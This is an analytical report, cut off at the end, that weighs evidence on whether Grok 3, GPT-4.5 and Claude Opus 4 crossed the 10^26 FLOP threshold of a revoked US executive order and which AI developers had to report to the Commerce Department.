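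Most of Grok 3's pretraining probably ran on the first 100,000 chips in Colossus, though some of them may have been idle at times. Buntz describes temporary generators, batteries to absorb surges in demand, mismatched firmware and faulty cables, all of which could have kept chips out of use for part of the autumn. xAI later doubled Colossus to about 200,000 chips, and a common error is to credit Grok 3 to the larger cluster, as the headline of Buntz's article does. Shilov described the expansion in January as still to come and intended for a later model, and xAI wrote in February that it was "preparing to train even larger models" on 200,000 chips.

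xAI did not disclose which number format it used to train Grok 3. An H100 can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the threshold counts operations regardless of precision, so 8-bit training would raise the total, perhaps to double. Buntz's article lists the H100's speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and is not used in ordinary training. Using that figure to estimate the compute of a 16-bit run would give an answer four times too high.

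**Post-training.** xAI wrote that it trained Grok 3's reasoning versions with reinforcement learning "at an unprecedented scale", but didn't say how much compute it used. Musk's tenfold figure in January covered only pretraining. The researchers' figure of 10 to 15 times at the launch may have included some reinforcement learning, which would explain why it was higher. BIS intended to count post-training, so it would add to the official total. xAI described its models as "still in training" on 19 February, so some of the post-training came after the revocation.

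Only two of these doubts, idle chips and exaggerated claims, would lower the count. The other two would raise it or leave it unchanged.

### When the run crossed the threshold

Lists of AI models go by release date, so Grok 3, the first entry above 10^26 FLOP on Epoch AI's list, appears under February 2025, although its training run had already started by September 2024. Its release date therefore doesn't establish the common claim that no model crossed the executive order's threshold while the order was in force. BIS's September 2024 remark about the models then in use doesn't establish it either, because BIS published it only nine days after the Labor Day weekend on which Colossus came online, when the Grok 3 run had barely started.

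xAI gave no exact date for the start of pretraining. Musk had announced in late July 2024 that training was under way at the Memphis site, but the full cluster was not yet running then, and it isn't clear how much of that early work went into Grok 3. Early September is the safer starting point for a run on 100,000 chips.

The end date of pretraining is better documented. Musk announced in early January 2025 that pretraining was complete. Junge also records an early January finish in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a viewer's notes on the February launch video. Both accounts go back to xAI, so they are not independent. But Musk made his announcement more than two weeks before Trump revoked the order, so he could not have adjusted the date afterwards to fall before or after the revocation.

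Grok 3 most likely crossed the threshold in October or November 2024, two to three months before the revocation. If xAI started the run on the whole cluster on 2 September and used 40 percent of its peak speed, the run passed 10^26 FLOP around 1 October. At the same speed, ten times Grok-2's compute takes 86 days. A run that ended in the first days of January must therefore have begun by about 9 October and passed the threshold by about 7 November. With only half the chips at 30 percent of peak speed, a run that began in September would have crossed in the middle of November.

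Even if those assumptions are somewhat off, it is hard to place the crossing after 20 January 2025. Pretraining would have to have ended below 10^26 FLOP, with reinforcement learning later making up the difference. Musk would then have been wrong about the tenfold ratio by a factor of about three, or wrong about the date.

So the common claim is false if it refers to training runs, but much better supported if it refers to released models, because no model available to the public on 20 January 2025 has a published Epoch AI estimate above the threshold.

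Grok 3 very probably met the order's interim test while the order was in force, even on the narrowest reading, which counts only computing already done. This is true whether or not xAI filed a report.

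## GPT-4.5, where public estimates disagree

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, ten days after Grok 3. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5's training compute as 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 36% below the threshold, and labels the figure "low-precision". Yet in its entry for a later Anthropic model, Epoch AI groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as "next-generation" models by compute. That grouping is hard to reconcile with its figures, which put Grok 3's compute at seven times GPT-4.5's.

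OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute, but most estimates based on the company's hardware are above 10^26 FLOP. These estimates are better evidence than the listed figure, and the model probably crossed the threshold, perhaps by a small margin.

### How benchmark imputation works

OpenAI disclosed neither the size of GPT-4.5 nor the amount of training data, so Epoch AI worked backwards from the model's test scores. The method has four steps:

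1. Collect scores on standard tests, both for the model in question and for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute. Scores start low, climb as compute grows, and flatten near the top.
3. Find the model's score on each curve and read off the matching amount of compute.
4. Take the median of the results from all the tests.

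Gains can vary widely from test to test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 scored 71.4 percent on GPQA, a set of science questions, against 53.6 percent for GPT-4o. On a multilingual knowledge test, the score rose only from 81.5 to 85.1 percent. Where the curve relating score to compute is nearly flat, a difference of a point or two can also mean a large difference in compute.

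Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models that got at least as much performance from their compute as the Llama 3 family. It wanted to estimate the training compute of newer models, and including older, less efficient ones would have made those estimates too high.

To check the method, Epoch AI refitted the curves without models whose compute is known, then compared its estimates for those models with the true values. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V2, a much smaller model, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 instead of 1.0 × 10^24, more than four times the true value. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest model in the check, so the estimate for GPT-4.5 is outside the range Epoch AI tested.

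### How likely a crossing is on the scores alone

A rough calculation, not from Epoch AI, shows that an estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP can rule out little. It assumes that the errors are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio of true to estimated compute follows a bell curve. It also assumes that the curve is centered on zero, so an estimate is as likely to be twice too high as twice too low.

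Take the factor of 2.2 as the average size of the error on this logarithmic scale. In a bell curve, the average distance from the center is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The standard deviation is therefore:

ln 2.2 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.99

The threshold is about 1.56 times the estimate. Its distance from the estimate, in standard deviations, is:

ln 1.56 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.45

About 33 percent of a bell curve lies more than 0.45 standard deviations above the center, so GPT-4.5 has about a one-in-three chance of having crossed the threshold, based on its test scores alone. If the spread is chosen to match the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, 5.0, the chance is 29 percent.

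### Why the scores may mislead

The calculation assumes the method is equally likely to err in either direction, which is doubtful for a model released in 2025. Imputation tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models because training methods improve. Epoch AI did not use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, for this reason. If the listed figure for GPT-4.5 is too high by a factor of two, the chance that it crossed the threshold falls to about one in eight.

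There is also reason to suspect an error in the other direction, because GPT-4.5 seems to have gained less from its compute than OpenAI hoped. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

A shortage of data may be part of the explanation. Lockwood's notes in *GPT 4.5* quote a discussion in which OpenAI staff described how they trained the model. One speaker said that, starting with GPT-4.5, data had replaced computing power as the tighter limit on some aspects of the work. If a developer lacks enough good data to match its computing power, extra operations raise the scores less than the curves predict, so imputation underestimates the computing power used in training.

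The scores can't show which of these errors is larger, so the hardware evidence matters more for GPT-4.5 than for most models.

### What the hardware implies

Epoch AI later estimated how OpenAI had spent its computing budget in 2024. For GPT-4.5, it started from the size of the cluster and the length of the training run rather than the 6.4 × 10^25 figure, explaining that it had more evidence about the cluster and the run length than about the number of operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentile for both ranges).

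Epoch AI did not convert these inputs into FLOP, but the conversion is simple. At 40 percent of peak speed, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. The low and high ends then give:

40,000 × 90 × (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

100,000 × 165 × (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP

At 30 percent of peak speed, the low end would be 0.9 × 10^26, just under the threshold. But that would require a small cluster, a short run and poor efficiency together. If the three inputs vary independently, with efficiency mostly between 30 and 50 percent, the estimate falls below 10^26 FLOP only about 2 percent of the time.

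The listed figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have required about 45 million chip-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, compared with 86 million in Epoch AI's low case.

Epoch AI's newer research on the presumed training site weakens this case somewhat. The range for the cluster came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and partly from another organization's estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, last updated in July 2026, the site had computing power equal to only about 29,000 H100s, well below the 40,000 chips in the low estimate, until a second building opened around 16 January 2025.

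At 40 percent of peak speed, 29,000 H100s would take 101 days to reach the threshold. They would perform 0.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and 1.6 × 10^26 in 165 days. Under the same assumptions about duration and efficiency as before, a run on these chips alone has about a 70 percent chance of exceeding the threshold.

OpenAI probably used more than that one site. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said in the same discussion that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company had to train across several. OpenAI also wrote at launch that it had used Azure "supercomputers", in the plural. If Goodyear was one of several sites, its 29,000 chips are a minimum. But the clusters might have been separate parts of the Goodyear site, and Epoch AI describes OpenAI only as a "likely" user of it.

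The efficiency of the run is also uncertain. One speaker recalled that the estimated time to completion was at first about two years, and that performance jumped after the team fixed a few problems. The early part of the run may therefore have been well below 40 percent of peak speed.

Epoch AI's rough cost estimates for the run imply similar totals. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses about $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 in its main text. In a footnote, Epoch AI expects the cost to be slightly below Grok 4's, which it puts at around $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the typical price in Epoch AI's spending analysis, and 40 percent of peak speed, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and $500 million buys about 3.6 × 10^26. At $3 per chip-hour, the lower total would fall to 0.95 × 10^26, below the threshold.

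The same article assumes that post-training cost $2 million, one percent of the pretraining cost. Whether the count includes post-training therefore matters little for GPT-4.5, unlike for o1 and o3.

### What OpenAI's remarks imply

Tootoonchian said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". According to another remark in the discussion, OpenAI treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 represents a tenfold increase (10 × 10 = 100).

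A tenfold jump from GPT-4 would give 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^26 across Epoch AI's range for that model. GPT-4.5 needed only 4.8 times GPT-4's estimated compute to cross the threshold, so OpenAI could have crossed it by reaching half its target. However, the remark was about an aim, and the tenfold jump may have included gains from better training methods as well as more computation.

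*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news summary published after the launch, suggests that GPT-4.5 may have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o would be 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The suggestion is based on OpenAI's statement that "every new order of magnitude of compute" brings new capabilities. That is weak evidence, because the statement is a general claim about scaling and does not compare GPT-4.5 with any particular model.

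OpenAI's prices are more informative. The company charged developers 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. Prices also reflect profit margins and chip shortages, but OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive".

Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4.5's training compute at only 1.7 times GPT-4o's, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.5 being a much larger model. If GPT-4.5 used five times as many parameters per token, the usual formula, in which compute is proportional to parameters times data, implies that OpenAI trained it on about a third as much data as GPT-4o. But OpenAI wrote that it had scaled up both compute and data.

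In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a more direct measure of the company's pretraining, the log-perplexity scores of its base models (models before post-training). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using it to compare progress between developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the data as 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

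Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in perplexity scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. GPT-4.5 scores about as well as the still later GPT-5.5, and he attributes its score to its size. This supports the view that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on a different scale from GPT-4o, and that public tests understate its compute.

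The scores do not show how much compute was used in training, though. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI did not provide. Better data or methods could also have lowered the score. The code sample was small, and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have affected comparisons between older and newer models.

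### The estimates side by side

The table converts each kind of evidence into FLOP. Only the first figure is Epoch AI's own estimate of GPT-4.5's total operations. The hardware and cost rows assume the hardware ran at 40 percent of its peak speed.

| Evidence | Main assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, Epoch AI | GPT-4.5 gained as much from its compute as the models used to fit the curves | 0.64 × 10^26 |
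| Goodyear site alone, Epoch AI | 29,000 H100-equivalents for 90 to 165 days | 0.9 to 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Cluster and duration, Epoch AI | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 |
| Cost, Epoch AI | $200 million to $500 million at $2 per chip-hour | 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^26 |
| OpenAI's "10x jump" | OpenAI reached ten times GPT-4's compute | 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^26 |

The rows are not independent, because Epoch AI produced most of the inputs and its cost figures may rest on the same guesses about the cluster. Still, only the test scores point clearly below the threshold, and there are specific reasons to think they understate this model's compute. A total between 1 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP fits the evidence best. The lower end of that range is the threshold, so GPT-4.5 probably crossed it, but this is much less certain than it is for Grok 3.

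### When OpenAI trained GPT-4.5

Epoch AI thinks the training run likely began in May 2024 and ended in September. It gives no evidence for those months, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that the model's knowledge ends in October 2023. That cutoff is consistent with a run in 2024 but does not date it precisely.

GPT-4.5's training run almost certainly began before the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, because the model launched only 38 days later, on 27 February. Even 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would have needed 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, leaving nine days for any remaining pretraining, all the post-training and the safety tests.

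If GPT-4.5 did cross the threshold, it probably did so before Grok 3, even though OpenAI released it later. A run that began in May 2024 would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of that month with 100,000 chips, or by early September with 29,000. Grok 3 most likely crossed in October or November.

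## Claude models and what Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI has never said whether GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold, but Anthropic has said a little more about its Claude models. In early 2025 it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, and in December 2026 two of its co-founders said that most of the Claude models released that year were also below 10^26 FLOP. Readers can therefore compare outside estimates of Claude's training compute, at least roughly, with Anthropic's statements.

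Epoch AI lists five Claude models and places only Claude Opus 4 above the threshold:

| Model | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence label | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Training cost |
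| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative | Comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its cost

Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. Mollick heard this after publishing an essay on the new models of February 2025 and added a note to the essay. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted that note.

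A cost can be turned into operations by working out how many chip-hours the money buys:

training compute ≈ (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed used

At $2 per hour, $50 million buys 25 million hours on an H100. At 40 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak speed, each hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, for a total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI reads Anthropic's remark as a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Its list doesn't give the prices and speeds behind that range, but ordinary assumptions reproduce both ends:

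| Cost | Price per H100-hour | Speed achieved | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 | 30% of 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| $50 million | $2 | 40% of 16-bit peak | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $90 million | $2 | 40% of 16-bit peak | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| $70 million | $2 | 40% of 8-bit peak | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The listed estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 is close to the range's logarithmic midpoint of 3.3 × 10^25.

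Reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, or $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is well above a few tens of millions. That budget would be enough only on a generous reading of the cost, combined with either 8-bit training or unusually cheap chips. Anthropic's explicit denial makes even that unlikely. The denial is second-hand and loosely worded, since it is unclear whose judgment "considered" refers to and what was counted, but it is consistent with the cost.

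It is less clear what the few tens of millions paid for. In December 2026 Anthropic published the pretraining loss of its models back to the original Claude. Pretraining loss is the same kind of measure as the log-perplexity that OpenAI released, so lower is better. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (informally called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279. Three separate pretraining runs could reach the same loss, but the simpler explanation is that Anthropic pretrained one base model and kept improving the later stages of training.

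If so, Anthropic may have quoted Mollick only the cost of the new work. Assuming the two models shared no training, Epoch AI's figures for 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet add up to 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still under the threshold.

The other possibility is that the quoted cost included the shared base. In that case, Epoch AI estimated largely the same training twice, using test scores for 3.5 Sonnet and cost for 3.7 Sonnet, and the results differ by only 6 percent. Neither method is nearly that precise, so some of the agreement is luck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also put the cost of 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". He added that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model. This rules out a hidden run above the threshold as the source of 3.5 Sonnet's abilities, but such a run could still have taken place.

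### How little supports the Opus 4 estimate

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months after the revocation. Epoch AI has no figures for the model's parameters, training data, cluster or cost. It bases its estimate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it puts at 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP in this entry. It reasons that Sonnet 4 "may be scaled up" from there, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, almost certainly took more compute than 3.5 Sonnet. It concludes that Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

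There is no stated evidence for the step from "more than 3.5 Sonnet" to a particular multiple. A figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is about four times the listed estimate for 3.5 Sonnet, and fifteen times the low end of the range Epoch AI gives for that model in its Opus 4 entry. Epoch AI also says Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, but its figures put one of those two models above the threshold and the other below it.

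The range that Epoch AI considers probable for Opus 4, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is centered on the 10^26 threshold on a logarithmic scale. If every part of that range is equally likely on that scale, Opus 4 had an even chance of crossing. The single listed figure of 1.5 × 10^26 makes the crossing look more certain than that, and anyone who uses the list to count models above the threshold will include Opus 4.

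Estimates of Opus 4's size are no more certain. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that it has about 3 trillion parameters, because a model of that size would suit the memory in a rack of Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra chips. Even if that is right, it is the total number of parameters, and the compute formula needs the number active on each token.

Anthropic told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, which was one good reason to expect a Claude model to cross the threshold. A model with three times the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have reached it.

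### The statements of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in reply to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, that many were well below that level, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the company's chief architect, said the same on X.

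Kaplan attributes most of the current growth in capability to rapid improvements in training methods. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. His claim is about the total compute for a single model.

Anthropic has been campaigning for a lower legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the disclosure helps that case. This interest is only a weak reason to doubt the disclosure. A company might understate its compute to escape regulation, but it is unlikely to do so while asking legislators to lower the threshold.

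The bigger difficulty is that neither statement gives a compute figure for any model or lists the models below 10^26 FLOP. "Most" refers to the number of models, so Anthropic's smaller ones, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, count toward the majority as much as its largest. Anthropic's claim that some of the models below the threshold had pushed the frontier is more informative, but it didn't say which ones.

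It didn't set out its method of counting either, apart from one point. As backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, noted, a follow-up on X made clear that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning. That removes what would have been the most obvious loophole. Several others remain:

- Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and Anthropic did not say whether it counts those operations.
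- If a smaller model learns by imitating a larger one, the larger model's training might or might not belong in the total.
- A company that converts 8-bit operations into their 16-bit equivalents would report half as many as the executive order's definition implies.

Anthropic has promised other kinds of disclosure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to follow, and says outside evaluators will check such figures. Figures on how a company divides its chips between tasks are useful, but they don't show how many operations went into one model.

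### Nesov's revised estimates

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer who has published detailed guesses about the size of leading models, replied to backslashN that the disclosure is compatible with Anthropic's largest models exceeding 10^26 FLOP. He meant Mythos and Fable, the company's top models of 2026, and probably Opus 5.5. He takes the statement to mean that some Opus models are below the threshold, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. This reading is fair, since a developer with every model below the threshold would presumably have said "all".

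Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 operations, and he now thinks the figure was about a quarter of that. The two guesses can be checked with the formula from the Llama case (6 × active parameters × tokens):

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
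| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing power, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 0.7 × 10^26 |

Cutting the parameters by less than a third halves the compute, because a smaller model also needs less data. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute again, to a quarter of the original. Using half as many chips, each running at half the speed because 16-bit arithmetic is slower, also cuts the number of operations performed in the same time to a quarter.

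Nesov estimates parameter counts largely from prices. He subtracts an assumed profit margin from what Anthropic charges per token to get the cost of running the model, which suggests how many parameters are active. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* derives gross margins of 83 to 89 percent from the larger Opus model and a guess of 1.3 trillion active parameters for Mythos 5. Those margins agreed with claims from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A smaller Opus would cost less to run and raise the margins further, so Nesov now also assumes that Anthropic's chips run at perhaps 40 percent of their capacity when serving customers, instead of 60 to 70 percent.

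Nesov changed at least four of his assumptions in response to a single sentence from Anthropic, although the old ones had fitted the available evidence well. The new assumptions are also guesses, and because he chose them to fit Anthropic's statement, they can't independently support it.

For the larger models, he uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, but only as a supposition. Before the disclosure, the commenter who guessed at the size of Opus 4 had thought Mythos was plausibly big enough to use 10^27 FLOP. Nesov also cut his forecast for Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed until 2027, from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of these numbers fell by a factor of three or four, but those for the largest models are all still above the threshold.

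### What this means for Opus 4

Kaplan's statement concerns models released in 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025. If the better methods Kaplan describes let a 2026 model match an older one with a third of the compute, a low total in 2026 doesn't rule out a higher one for Opus 4. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

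The disclosure can be tied to Opus 4 more directly, but this depends on two guesses that Anthropic has not confirmed. The first is from Nesov's comment on Opus 4.8, where he suspects that Anthropic built it on the same pretraining run as Opus 4. The second is that Opus 4.8 is among the 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP. Its total includes the shared pretraining plus everything Anthropic added later, so if both guesses are right, the pretraining of Opus 4 must also have been below 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's revised figure, about half of Epoch AI's estimate, would then apply to Opus 4.

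It's unclear whose estimates Kaplan meant when he said that public estimates have typically been too high. They can't mainly be Epoch AI's. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, shows that almost none of the leading models of the past year have even a crude estimate, using charts that she and colleagues at Our World in Data made from Epoch AI's database. Kaplan was probably answering informal guesses like Nesov's. But those guesses and the Opus 4 entry rest on the same assumption, that a successor to a known model must have been scaled up a good deal.

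A fairly small bias of this kind could change the answer. If Epoch AI's whole range for Opus 4 is too high by a factor of 1.5, the corrected range is 3.3 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, and the chance that the model crossed the threshold falls from one in two to about one in five. If the range is too high by a factor of two, its corrected top barely reaches the threshold. The disclosure doesn't establish either correction for a 2025 model, but it makes a downward correction more likely than an upward one. Opus 4 was probably below 10^26 FLOP, though a total somewhat above that would not be surprising, and it shouldn't appear on a list of known crossings.

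### How far it carries over to other developers

Anthropic's budget helps explain how estimates go wrong. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the prices used above, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could have afforded dozens of such runs but mostly chose to train with less compute.

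If Anthropic's spending quadrupled from 2023 to 2024, it reached about $1.7 billion. Training Opus 4 with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost roughly an eighth of that. The budget therefore doesn't rule out the estimate, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic spent the money on a run of that size.

Estimates that infer a large run from a company's large stock of chips are therefore weakened the most. The main example from early 2025 is Gemini 2.0 Pro. Anthropic's experience is a reason to give less weight to the case that this model crossed the threshold, but it is not evidence of what Google did.

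Grok 3 is hardly affected. xAI disclosed which cluster it used, and Epoch AI's estimate would have to be more than four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. The case for GPT-4.5 is weaker than for Grok 3 but stronger than for Opus 4. Analysts had to guess which chips OpenAI used and for how long, and they may have assumed too large a share of the available hardware, as Nesov seems to have done for Opus. But OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as very large and said it had scaled up compute, while no comparable statement exists for Opus 4.

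机器之心 also reports losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. These near-identical values support the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o or a very similar model, and they make a much larger base model for o3 less likely than it seemed. If neither model has a much larger base than GPT-4o, only reinforcement learning could have pushed its training compute over 10^26 FLOP.

They also show why test scores mislead for such models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the three Sonnet models with the same loss score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On the same index, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, although GPT-4.5 has the better pretraining loss. A curve that converts scores into training compute would give a higher estimate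 for o3 than for GPT-4.5. It would also give a higher estimate for each successive Sonnet model, even if Anthropic had done no new pretraining. Estimating compute from benchmark scores is safest for models from before 2025, when reinforcement learning contributed less to the scores.

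## Who had to report before the order was revoked

The reporting rule covered more developers than a list of models above 10^26 FLOP would suggest. A company also had to report if it planned a training run above that threshold, trained a biology model with more than a thousandth of that compute, or had a large enough cluster of chips. On 20 January 2025, about six AI developers probably met at least one of these conditions, although none had released a general-purpose model known to be above 10^26 FLOP. There is no public information on which of them filed reports.

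### What the government asked for and received

BIS first demanded reports in a survey it sent out on 26 January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it that month as requiring companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety results. That is much broader than the order's threshold, and she was probably speaking loosely. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, which quotes her, names OpenAI, Google and Amazon as examples of companies competing in AI, not as recipients of the survey.

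The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced on 29 January that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information" and must also report large computing clusters. It gives no names either. BIS later called the survey "mandatory" in its proposed rule but a "pilot survey" in its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Most likely, recipients had to answer, and BIS was testing its questions before writing a permanent rule.

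The best evidence that companies did report comes from October 2024. The Commerce Department wrote in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers had notified it of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. Commerce was therefore receiving plans, not only reports of finished training, well before any permanent rule required them.

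The statement does not show that anyone had reported a run above 10^26 FLOP. Commerce did not name any companies, say how many there were, or give an amount of compute, and a developer could have answered the survey with test results for a much smaller model. The number of recipients, their answers and any later updates are not public. A company that BIS overlooked, or that was still unknown in January 2024, may never have received a formal demand. Outsiders can therefore work out which companies met the conditions for reporting, but not which of them reported.

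BIS published one estimate, in September 2024, that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range is very wide given that BIS had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier, but BIS needed only an upper limit to show that the rule would not burden small businesses. In the Federal Register notice, BIS also predicted 5,000 hours of paperwork a year for all respondents together, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

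Researchers outside government had less information because companies' reports to BIS were confidential. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written early that year, found no publicly known model above 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) said that no model had been "officially reported" above the threshold as of July 2024, which can only mean that nobody had said so in public. If OpenAI started training GPT-4.5 on a large cluster in May, that run may already have crossed the threshold by July.

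### Reporting a run before it starts

The proposed rule's quarterly notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would have covered the next six months, so the periods overlapped. A company that had planned by April to start a run on 1 October would have reported it in April and again in July.

Under this calendar, the government would have learned of the two clearest cases long before the public did, and before either model had been trained. Grok 3's main run probably began in September or early October 2024, so xAI would have declared it by 15 July, seven months before the release. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-4.5's training began in May 2024, OpenAI would have declared that run by 15 April, more than ten months before the release.

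The test also depends on what a developer intended, which may differ from what it did. If the tenfold jump that OpenAI aimed for with GPT-4.5 referred to compute alone, the company would have had to declare the run even if the run later stopped at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. It is therefore easier to show that OpenAI had to report than to show that GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold.

The last notice would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation, and would have covered plans up to 15 July. Little public evidence of such plans exists, and the draft did not define how firm a plan had to be to count. A company with chips on order and a rough target for its next model might reasonably have decided either to report or not to.

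### The lower threshold for biology models

The order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent proteins, DNA or RNA. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier for Claude, 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million on H100s, while 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, which a startup or a research institute could afford.

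Three models are known to have passed it by early 2025 or shortly afterwards:

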